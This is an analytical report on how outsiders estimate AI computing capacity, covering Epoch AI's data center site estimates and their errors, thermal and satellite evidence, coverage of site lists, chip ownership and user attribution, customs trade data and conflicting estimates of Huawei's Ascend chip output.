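Epoch AI's largest published error was at Fairwater, where it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. This led to an estimate of 1.5 GW, which Epoch AI recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. Evaporating water removes a lot of heat, so a fan on a cooling tower implies far more megawatts than a similar fan that only blows air over dry coils. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the first building 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the original estimate.

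The factor of 1.4 could not have covered this mistake, because the analyst had chosen the wrong model. Comparing the result with the building's floor area revealed the error, but a smaller error might have produced a plausible result. Epoch AI no longer lists its cooling model among the sources for Fairwater, and relies on company statements, filings and chip data as well as images.

Estimates for Fairwater still differ widely. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) lists the first facility at 114 MW across two halls, less than a third of Epoch AI's figure. SynMax does not explain where these capacities come from. The difference is too large for PUE to explain, so at least one figure must be wrong or cover only part of the facility.

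Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, even though one building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover them. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* uses images, regulatory filings, chip efficiency and reports by others to estimate 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100 equivalents for the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses.

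Without visible cooling, those numbers have one fewer independent check. An error in them could also affect Epoch AI's estimate of Amazon's chips, including its Trainium2 total, because Epoch AI bases that estimate partly on its analysis of Amazon's data centers. Epoch AI expects this building design to become less common as chips use more power in less space.

### What more images, heat and meter readings would add

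More frequent images would help date construction. Epoch AI's Abilene page has five high-resolution images, the latest from July 2026. Epoch AI counts the last two buildings as running from November 1, because Building 8 in March looked roughly like Building 3 had the previous September, about seven months before Building 3's expected start. The two buildings account for a quarter of the site's estimated computing power.

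A building can look finished before its chips are running. Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete on March 24, 2026, although they had fewer cars parked outside than the first two. A month later, Oracle said 200 MW was operational, which matched the first two buildings alone. Epoch AI now estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 began operating in late May. These delays also affected its forecasts. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that Abilene would pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026. By its current estimates, that happened around November 2026.

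Thermal images can help fill this gap, because cooling equipment warms up when the chips are working. SynMax flew a drone over Abilene in late 2025 and found that the cooling units for the first two buildings were warm throughout. It called this definitive evidence of AI workloads, but heat only shows that equipment is using power, not which chips are inside or what they are computing.

SynMax's flight over Fairwater in August 2026 gave a less clear result. Some sections of one hall's cooling equipment were warm and others were close to the air temperature, which suggested the hall was only partly loaded. The other hall gave no strong signal, which SynMax attributed to cooling units on the side of the building, which a camera above cannot see well, rather than to the hall being off. The flight was also around midday, when sunlight warms roofs and idle equipment and makes the chips' heat harder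 to distinguish.

Satellites can take thermal images of a data center without anyone visiting the site. SatVu launched its second thermal satellite in March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. At that resolution, it could distinguish a warm group of cooling units from a cold one, but could not count small fans. SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its images often reveal a site starting up days or weeks before the owner announces it. A large heat signal does not by itself identify an AI data center, since SatVu has also photographed a 700 MW cryptocurrency mine, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*.

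Utility records would give better evidence of power than any image. A meter records what the site draws, so monthly peak readings would show each building starting up and set a lower limit on the site's capacity. Few utilities publish individual customers' readings, though. The readings would also have to include power generated on site, which can be substantial. At Abilene, for example, permit documents give the gas turbines an initial capacity of 360 MW, according to Cleanview.

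A site with many chips could still have a low meter reading. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Meters also cannot identify the chips. If Google ran all its Omaha buildings at full power, the first and third would use nearly the same amount of electricity, although Epoch AI estimates that the third has almost three times the computing power.

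## How many AI data centers does the public record miss?

Analysts can only estimate the power of data centers that someone has already found. By late November 2026, Epoch AI had listed 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. On December 3, it estimated that its list covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

### How sites come to light

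Data centers have no public queue like the ones for power plants waiting to join the US grid, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, so three people spent most of a summer building a list. They read hundreds of state environmental permits, mostly for backup generators, then checked the developers' websites, where one project could lead to 20 more. Investor presentations often gave the megawatts and timing of each phase. The Texas permit database had 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate project there, but listed it as Longhorn Data Center.

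Epoch AI learns of most of its sites from news, company announcements, social media and other people's databases, and uses satellite images to locate them. After the *New York Times* reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, Epoch AI's staff looked through images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, such as the new Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across nearby while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio. Grid operators' plans for new demand can also point to large projects.

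Images work well here because a report had already narrowed the search to one county. Searching a whole country at the resolution needed to see cooling fans would cost far more.

Large American sites are the easiest to find because they attract press coverage, they are visible even in free satellite images, and many US states and counties put permits online. Epoch AI also looks for the largest sites first, although it accepts smaller ones abroad to balance the list.

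When Cleanview's staff found a project, they also searched for others in the same city or county. This works in established clusters but is less useful for upcoming construction. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the US are coming to rural areas* (2026) found that 39% of planned US data centers are in counties that have none today. Pew's counts come from Data Center Map, a commercial directory, so they omit any data centers the directory has missed.

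### Where the 46% comes from

Coverage is the computing power running at listed sites divided by the computing power running worldwide. Nobody can observe the worldwide total directly, so Epoch AI uses its estimate of chip sales and allows for a delay before the chips start running.

Epoch AI published the numbers behind an earlier estimate, for March 31, 2026. The listed sites had 5.2 million H100e in operation. Assuming a three-month delay, the right comparison is with the 20.2 million H100e that companies had sold by the end of 2025, so

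coverage = 5.2 million ÷ 20.2 million ≈ 26%.

With a six-month delay, the total for comparison would be about 16 million H100e, and coverage would be 32%. With no delay, coverage would be about 21%, because companies probably sold another 5 million H100e in the first three months of 2026.

A rough calculation gives a result similar to the December estimate. The five largest sites on Epoch AI's list have about 1.1 H100e per kilowatt of IT power. At that ratio, the 15.7 GW on the whole list would be about 17 million H100e. If sales have kept to their trend, companies had sold roughly 40 million by the end of September, so the list would cover 43% of them. This only checks the arithmetic, since all the inputs come from Epoch AI.

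The interval is wide partly because the numerator and denominator are both estimates. Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's computing power to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80% of the time for record-holding sites, and within a factor of 1.5 for the others. Errors that affect only one site partly cancel out across a list of 99, but shared errors do not. For instance, if Epoch AI is wrong about which TPUs Google installed in early 2026, it is wrong about every Google building that opened then.

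The top of the coverage interval is 2.6 times the bottom. If the top of the interval for total sales is twice the bottom, as it is for most of Epoch AI's chip estimates, and the errors are independent, then the site estimates and the delay together contribute a twofold range of their own. Finding more sites would raise the coverage figure but not remove either source of uncertainty.

The estimate has risen quickly since Epoch AI launched the list.

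| Date | Sites on the list | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | about 15% |
| July 2026 | more than 60 | 27% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 2026 | 99 | 46% |

The 2025 figure comes from Epoch AI's launch announcement and the September figure from its *AI data centers*. Most of the rise probably came from adding sites rather than from construction at known ones. The five sites that are now the largest grew from about 2.1 million H100e in March to 4.9 million in November, but the world total roughly doubled in that time, so they grew only slightly faster than the total.

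Undiscovered data centers account for only part of the other 54%. Some of those chips may be in warehouses, if installation takes longer than Epoch AI assumes. Others may be at listed sites whose computing power Epoch AI has underestimated.

### A hundred sites against five thousand

SemiAnalysis lists more than 5,000 facilities, far more than Epoch AI, but it covers data centers in general, including colocation buildings, whose operators rent space to other companies. In its product descriptions, SemiAnalysis does not state how many of the listed facilities hold AI chips, or what share of the world's AI compute the list covers.

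An academic inventory, *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), identified 9,946 data centers worldwide from nearly 15,000 web pages. Only 181 met its standard for public evidence of AI use at the site. It left the rest unresolved, since a lack of public evidence does not show that a building has no AI chips.

The lists also count different things. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data center if they have the same hardware owner or operator and are less than about 10 km apart. Cleanview's *Data centers in the United States* counted 4,607 data center buildings on 1,535 campuses in November 2026, but only 1,420 of the buildings were operating. In Data Center Map's *About our Data*, a facility can be a single room.

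Even one tracker's counts can be hard to compare over time. Construction Dive reported that the number of operating US projects in Cleanview's data rose 124% between March and August 2026. The March figures came from project-level data and the August figures from Cleanview's public website. The number of operating data centers is unlikely to have actually doubled in five months, so much of the increase probably comes from finding existing data centers or counting them differently.

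A fair comparison would use the share of AI compute each list covers. SemiAnalysis very likely covers more than 46%, because its list is much longer and it also tracks leased capacity, but it has not published a figure.

### What the other open lists are good for

Epoch AI's older database of GPU clusters has more than 500 entries, but it is less complete than the site list. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* built it from Google searches for terms such as "H100 cluster" in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025. An AI model extracted about 2,500 possible systems from 20,000 web pages, and researchers then looked for details of each one.

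This method finds what companies choose to announce. The database covered 43% of the H100s that Meta was thought to own at the end of 2024, about 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. It covered 20–37% of all H100s and H200s but less than 4% of TPUs. The researchers believe the overall distribution is broadly representative. But with gaps this uneven, a ranking of companies would mostly show which ones publicize their clusters. The database is better suited to tracking how the largest systems have grown, since companies have more reason to announce those, though it had a plausible match for only about half of the 25 largest known training runs.

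*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data center projects outside the United States. The researchers asked an AI search tool whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects" and checked the results by hand. The data ends in the third quarter of 2024 and includes projects that were only planned. Few sources gave a number of GPUs, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power. The dataset can show where companies and governments announced projects, and sometimes who operates them, but not how much AI compute is running. The wording of the question also favors projects that governments present as national infrastructure.

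Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's OpenStreetMap-based atlas can show which US counties have many data centers, and the laboratory has added maps of infrastructure and growth projections (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2026). But the atlas does not identify AI sites, and the laboratory was still validating the locations.

Business Insider counted US data centers using generator permits, which operators had to file whether or not they wanted publicity. Its count is therefore a better guide to the total number of US data centers than a list built from announcements. But the permits don't show whether a diesel generator backs up AI chips or a bank's servers, so the count is of little use for estimating how many of the sites are used for AI.

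### Small sites, leased halls and missing permits

Epoch AI warns that many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a lot of AI compute. The number of missing sites depends on their size. If sales have reached about 40 million H100e, the missing 54% is about 22 million, which would fill around 200 sites of 100,000 H100e each, or more than 2,000 sites of 10,000.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 MW. It cites Pilz and Heim (2023), who estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers of all kinds above that size (70% interval) and thought this was probably an undercount. The missing compute is therefore unlikely to all be in 10 MW sites, even with several years of construction since then.

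Power use alone would not identify the AI sites either. The US has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. A 1 MW AI site, enough for about 1,000 H100e, uses about as much electricity as a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse.

Leased halls are hard to find at any size because the building may already be on a list under its landlord's name. One known example is xAI's cluster in Atlanta, with 11,000 H100s and about 1,400 older A100s. Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists the cluster at 17 MW. xAI occupies only part of the building, so analysts cannot work out its share from the cooling equipment outside. The chip count is public because Business Insider found it in documents submitted to Develop Fulton, a local development agency. A tenant that files no such documents could go unnoticed, even if satellite images show the building clearly.

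Epoch AI also mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, so new chips in an older building may be missing from its list.

Many authorities outside the United States do not publish permits online. Without them, analysts may still see a completed building in images, but they are less likely to learn its owner, planned size or opening date. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites on Epoch AI's list were in China, and attributes this to what open sources can verify. Epoch AI believes its list includes most of the sites that have held or will hold the record for computing power between 2024 and 2028, but says it may have missed a large one outside the United States.

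### Estimating what nobody has listed

Researchers could estimate the number of missing sites by sampling. Suppose they picked 200 of the academic inventory's 9,765 unresolved facilities at random, investigated each one thoroughly, and found AI chips at 10. At that 5% rate, the unresolved facilities would include about 490 AI sites, with a 95% range of about 270 to 880. Estimating their computing power would take a larger sample, because one huge site can have more than a hundred small ones combined. It would be better to investigate every large facility and sample only the small ones. Neither approach would find sites missing from the inventory, and investigators might still miss leased halls.

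Another approach uses the overlap between two lists. Ecologists count fish this way. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see what share of a second catch has marks. For data centers, the formula is

total sites ≈ sites on list A × sites on list B ÷ sites on both.

Suppose list A has 60 AI data centers, list B has 50, and 30 are on both. List A contains 30 of list B's 50 data centers, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all AI data centers, the total is 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100. The two lists together contain 80 different data centers, so about 20 are on neither.

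This formula only works if being on one list does not make a site more likely to be on the other. Real lists don't meet this condition because large American sites are easy for everyone to find. Suppose there are 80 large sites and 120 small ones worldwide, and each list has 60 of the large sites but only 6 of the small ones. Even if the compilers worked separately, the lists would share about 45 large sites and almost no small ones. The formula would then give 66 × 66 ÷ 45, or about 97 sites, when there are 200.

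The problem is worse when one list copies from another. The open tracker described in UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources* starts from Epoch AI's data and adds permits, land records and press reports. If a tracker contains every site on Epoch AI's list, the formula's total equals the number of sites in the tracker, as if none were missing.

Separate sources can also miss the same data centers. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) started from vendor records and checked them against aerial images and OpenStreetMap. It warns that the vendor records may be out of date and that the images and maps may not yet show new buildings. A newly opened data center could therefore be missing from all three.

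Other errors make the estimate too high instead. If one list has Longhorn Data Center and another has OpenAI Stargate, a researcher may not realize that they are the same project. In the example with 100 sites, missing 5 of the 30 matches would raise the estimate to 120. The estimate would also be too high if the two lists specialized in different countries, because they would have fewer sites in common.

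Researchers can reduce these problems by matching sites by location and estimating large and small sites separately in each country. They also need lists built from different evidence. A subscriber could compare Epoch AI's list with SemiAnalysis's, but both firms rely on permits and satellite images, so the estimated total would probably be too low. Generator permits and a systematic thermal survey would be a better pair, because a site with no permit online would still give off heat. But a small AI hall in a shared building could be missing from both lists, since neither the generators nor the heat would distinguish it from the other tenants.

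## Can the chips be assigned to owners, users and countries?

Even a complete list of data centers would not show who owns the chips in each building or who uses them. At Stargate Abilene, Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own the building, Oracle buys the chips and OpenAI uses them. All of these companies are American and the site is in Texas, so a count by country is the same whichever company the chips are assigned to.

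Megaspeed's chips are harder to assign to one country. The nominally Singaporean company bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Those servers count toward Singapore if assigned by owner, China if assigned by user, and wherever the data centers are if assigned by location.

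### Who bought the chips?

The free estimates of ownership come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which divides Epoch's totals for chip sales among the main buyers. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are simple to assign, at least through 2025, because each company kept its own, so most of the work is in assigning Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia doesn't publish a list of its buyers, but it regularly tells investors that its largest customers supply about half of its data center revenue. The group of customers behind that figure has changed. For the quarters ending in January and July 2025, Nvidia gave about 50% for "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it gave slightly over 50% for "hyperscalers", which its finance chief said meant five companies, so Meta was now included. On a like-for-like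 basis, the largest buyers' share fell, although the reported figure stayed near 50%.

Nvidia also has to estimate some customers' purchases, because it sells much of its hardware through server assemblers. It estimates these indirect purchases from order information, product specifications and internal sales data, according to its annual report. Epoch AI assumes that the 50% includes them.

Epoch AI divides this half among companies using estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and Omdia. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue. Omdia estimated how many Nvidia AI chips each company bought in 2024, with 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. Epoch AI uses only the relative sizes of Omdia's numbers, scaling them so that the five companies add up to 45% of Nvidia's revenue. It then averages the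 two sets of shares and divides by 0.88, because data center products brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024.

| Company | Bloomberg, January 2025 | Omdia, scaled | Epoch AI's average | Share of data center revenue, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 18% | 19% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 8.4% | 9.5% | 11% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 7.4% | 7% | 8% |
| Google | 5.6% | 6.3% | 7% | 8% |

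Both sources estimate that Microsoft bought about twice as much as Meta, the next largest buyer. The order of Amazon and Google is less certain. Bloomberg had Google ahead in August 2024, at 7% to Amazon's 6%, but put Amazon ahead five months later. Epoch AI's average for Google is higher than either estimate in the table, perhaps because it gives weight to the August figure.

Epoch AI thinks Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, but it had no newer analyst estimates for 2025. It therefore adjusted the 2024 shares to fit Nvidia's statements and the companies' capital spending. It raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data center products from 11% to about 13%, because at 11%, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen in 2025 while Meta was spending more on AI. It kept Microsoft at 21% and raised Amazon and Google to about 9% each.

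The capital spending check is loose. When Epoch AI estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending, it got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, both lower than the shares it uses. One percentage point of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue is about $2 billion, so the difference for Microsoft is roughly $6 billion of hardware. The check is even looser for Google and Amazon, which spend heavily on their own chips. Amazon's capital spending also includes warehouses.

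There is even less evidence on Oracle. Bloomberg's analysts did not cover it, so the only analyst estimate for 2024 is Omdia's 125,000 chips, or roughly 5% of Nvidia's data center revenue. For 2025, Epoch AI starts from Oracle's capital spending of about $35 billion, half of Meta's, which implies a share of about 6%. It raises this to 7–8% because Oracle leases its buildings and spends most of its capital on equipment. At 7–8%, Oracle would have bought just over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene, Oracle's largest project, had about 250,000 by September. It is plausible that half of Oracle's purchases went there, but a third or two thirds would also be plausible, so this is a weak check on the estimated share.

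A share of revenue also differs slightly from a share of chips, because the largest buyers pay less. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, the number of chips they receive per dollar, relative to the market average, is

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d).

SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers get discounts of 5–10%. If they buy half of all the chips, they get 3–6% more chips than their share of chip revenue suggests, and Epoch AI raises its estimates of their chip counts by that much.

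Estimates of who buys AMD's chips are less certain than those for Nvidia's. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of AMD's MI300X chips in 2024 and Microsoft 30%. Epoch AI doubts that two buyers took that much and treats both figures as high. For 2025, it estimates Meta's share at 30% to 60%. This uncertainty affects estimates of Meta's total computing power, since AMD supplied about a fifth of it.

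Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e across all chip families at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. The five hyperscalers together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Smaller owners' chip counts can be easier to estimate if the owners publish enough. CoreWeave reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW at the end of 2024, up from 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW a year earlier. The added chips used 290 MW ÷ 197,000, or about 1.47 kW each, close to the 1.45 kW that Epoch AI calculates for an H100 from server specifications. CoreWeave stopped giving GPU counts in 2025 but reported 850 MW at the end of the year. From this, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 497,000 GPUs running, or 781,000 H100e. At typical rental prices and 80% use, those GPUs would have earned $4.9 billion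 in 2025, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

Few other chip-rental companies publish this much. Epoch AI can't identify the owners of roughly a quarter of the computing power Nvidia has sold. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so the unassigned share is more than 3 million H100e, four times CoreWeave's fleet. Dozens of neoclouds may own most of it. Some of them are building what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the US promote but companies usually own. Sovereign AI supplied 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025.

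The simple rule for TPUs also stops working in 2026. Broadcom's Hock Tan spoke of 1 GW of TPUs for Anthropic that year. Epoch AI converts this to about 600,000 chips and expects Anthropic to own 10–20% of the year's production.

### Who runs work on them?

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so they barely appear in a table of owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute available to them and three other developers, including idle chips. The table gives these estimates for the end of 2025, from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

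| Developer | H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimated split |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A power estimate by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimated split |
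| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Its two Memphis sites |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its total power over time. Its capacity roughly tripled during 2025, from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, after a delay for installation. This works out to about 890 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI's power figures refer to IT power and a 10% chance that they refer to facility power.

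A second estimate comes from OpenAI's cloud bill, which was $16.3 billion in 2025. At the prices of the time, that implies about 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year, 6% less than the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000. Spending is harder to use because the total covers a whole year, so an estimator has to guess how fast it was rising in December.

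Anthropic has not published a power figure, so Epoch AI relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. A competitor may have reasons to make that number look small, and Epoch AI widens its range accordingly. It then allows for Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide less computing power per megawatt, and gets

1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e.

An estimate based on Anthropic's spending is lower. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although the memo puts its power at about three quarters of OpenAI's. If its computing power were also 42% of OpenAI's, it would have had about 730,000 H100e, below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or it may pay less per unit of computing power because it rents many Trainium chips and TPUs.

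Estimates for individual sites help to choose between these figures. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic held 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A Mississippi site with about 200,000 more is probably Anthropic's too. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a total of 730,000 looks too low. But this argument relies on Epoch AI's own site estimates, and the Indiana estimate can't be checked against cooling equipment because none is visible there.

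For developers that rent chips, the totals also depend on which chips are counted as theirs. Amazon and Google run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI includes the chips they use for this in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for them. It leaves the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI doesn't pay for them. Including them could add up to about 25% to OpenAI's total, so part of the gap between the OpenAI and Anthropic totals comes from the companies' contracts with cloud providers.

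A contract's announced value is a poor guide to how much compute a customer has on a given date. In 2025, Meta agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion by the end of 2031, an average of about $2.3 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had about $2 billion of revenue, and only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each supplied more than 10% of it. Meta therefore paid at most about $200 million that quarter, roughly a third of the contract's average rate.

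Rentals can also change which developer uses a chip overnight, even though the chip stays where it is. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, $1.25 billion a month to rent all of the first site and part of the second. At least 280,000 H100e changed users as a result. Google, which owns more AI compute than any other company and rents some of it to Anthropic, has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October.

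DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of companies that own their chips, so the difficulty is estimating what share of the parent's chips each division uses. Google said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. That half includes the compute that runs Gemini, DeepMind's main model, for paying businesses. Epoch AI's median assumption is that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% of the total. It multiplies this share by the 3.4 million H100e that it thinks Google had running. Epoch AI says these percentages involve significant guesswork. The evidence on Meta is weaker, and includes offhand remarks on a podcast that 50–60% of its GPUs ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

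These intervals are so wide that DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI. A better count of Google's chips would barely narrow DeepMind's interval, because most of the uncertainty is about what share of those chips went to DeepMind.

### Which country are they in?

Most AI chips cross at least one border before anyone uses them, and customs offices record the shipments. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched an explorer that combines these records with data on domestic production. It estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The basic accounting for a count of this kind is

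hardware staying in a country = domestic production + imports − exports.

The 72% is close to the 71% that American hyperscalers own, but this is a coincidence. Hyperscalers have data centers abroad, and many chips in the United States belong to neoclouds or xAI.

Unlike the other methods, customs records don't depend on finding a building or on a company's statements. Their main weakness is that no product code covers only AI hardware. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* adds up trade under three international product codes, 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, which cover servers, GPUs and computer parts. These codes also cover ordinary computer equipment, and some AI products fall under other codes. World imports under the three codes rose from about $24 billion in January 2022, before the AI boom, to $50 billion in July 2025. If trade in ordinary equipment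 stayed level, only about half of the later figure came from the growth of AI.

Customs offices also classify the same goods differently. The table adds up the Federal Reserve's monthly figures for trade from Taiwan to the United States between January and July 2025.

| Code | Imports recorded by the US | Exports recorded by Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 (processing units, including servers) | $27.6 billion | $19.1 billion |
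| 8471.80 (other computer units) | $8.8 billion | $32.7 billion |
| 8473.30 (computer parts) | $23.0 billion | $9.6 billion |
| Total | $59.4 billion | $61.5 billion |

The totals differ by less than 4%, but the figures for 8471.80 differ almost fourfold, so adding the three codes together is much safer than using any one of them. The sum includes more ordinary equipment, though, and doesn't separate GPUs from power supplies. Customs values are in dollars, so an estimator still has to work out how much computing power each dollar bought.

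*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports a similar mismatch between Malaysia and China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling is one possible explanation. Another is that Malaysia recorded the same goods under a different code, since the Taiwanese figures show that a gap this large can appear within a single code without smuggling. Whatever the cause, an estimate based on Malaysia's records would assign $3.2 billion of servers to the wrong country.

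Assembly in a third country causes a different problem. Mexico's exports of these products to the United States almost tripled between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, and Vietnam's grew 2.5-fold. A GPU that travels from Taiwan to a Mexican server factory and then to Texas counts as an import twice. Subtracting Mexico's exports should correct this, but a finished server is worth more than the GPUs inside it. If Mexico imports $8 billion of GPUs and exports them in servers worth $12 billion, the formula gives it minus $4 billion of AI hardware, unless the servers' other parts were also imported under the same trade codes.

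According to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), domestic production and recorded chip imports together account for only half of the chips the United States consumes. Many of the rest probably arrive inside finished products such as phones and servers, so looking only for bare chips would miss them.

Goods that pass through a trading hub are also easy to assign to the wrong country. United Nations data list Hong Kong and mainland China separately, so a shipment between them counts as an export. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. That is more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate of 400,000 H100e for all of Nvidia's official sales to China from 2022 to 2025. Including Hong Kong therefore changes a count of the compute in China a lot, although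 those chips are not yet running.

More detailed trade records can connect a country to an owner. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, comb.ines Southeast Asian trade data with company records to trace who owns a $4.6 billion chip importer that appears to be Megaspeed. But customs records don't show who logs in to a server after it arrives. Epoch AI's ownership figure for China and a count of the hardware located there both leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

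### Where paid data adds the most

SemiAnalysis claims to assign chips to owners, users and countries in more detail. It covers more than 60 buyers, compared with the seven companies named in Epoch AI's main estimates. Most of the additional buyers are probably neoclouds and others in the quarter of Nvidia's compute that Epoch AI cannot assign. The five hyperscalers, xAI and CoreWeave owned about 78% of all AI compute sold by the end of 2025, so a researcher who only needs data on the largest owners doesn't need the subscription.

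At the country level, paid data probably helps least with national totals. SemiAnalysis' trade dashboard also uses customs records, and faces the same problems with codes and re-exports. The firm's list of more than 6,000 facilities should help it place chips within a country, and the firm also claims to detect what customs offices miss. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), reports that the firm's data show more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China.

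The gap is widest for users. The five developers in Epoch AI's table together had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter. No free source names the users of the rest, and for the five developers, free sources give only year-end company totals. SemiAnalysis says its site data includes the end customers, information an outsider would need to follow a deal like Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1.

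The paid data may not help much with the split inside Google. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training takes roughly 40% of all Google's compute. Epoch AI notes that this is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that half goes to its cloud business, which would not include that training. That would leave only about 10% for search, advertising, maps, self-driving cars and everyone who uses Gemini outside work.

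## Why do the counts for China differ so much?

Huawei produces about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies make, but it does not publish how many chips it makes. It is not listed on a stock exchange, so outsiders cannot estimate the number by dividing quarterly chip revenue by the price per chip. Chinese buyers also obtained many chips and parts despite US export controls, and the people who moved them had good reason to keep them out of customs records.

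Estimates of how many Ascend AI chips Huawei made in 2025 differ by a factor of four. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, puts production at 805,000. The *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 800,000, according to TrendForce. The brokerage Bernstein estimated 700,000, as did an analyst at the bank Mizuho, whose forecast appears in TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). But Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

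### Chips, dies and computing power

Some reports count chips and others count processor dies. Huawei's main models in 2025 were the 910B, which has one die, and the 910C, which has two. According to *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg story reprinted by Gulf News, Huawei expected to have up to 1 million dies for 2025, including stock, and to supply about 300,000 910Cs. Those 910Cs would use about 600,000 dies. If the remaining dies, up to 400,000, went into 910Bs, Huawei would have made up to 700,000 chips, the same total as Bernstein's.

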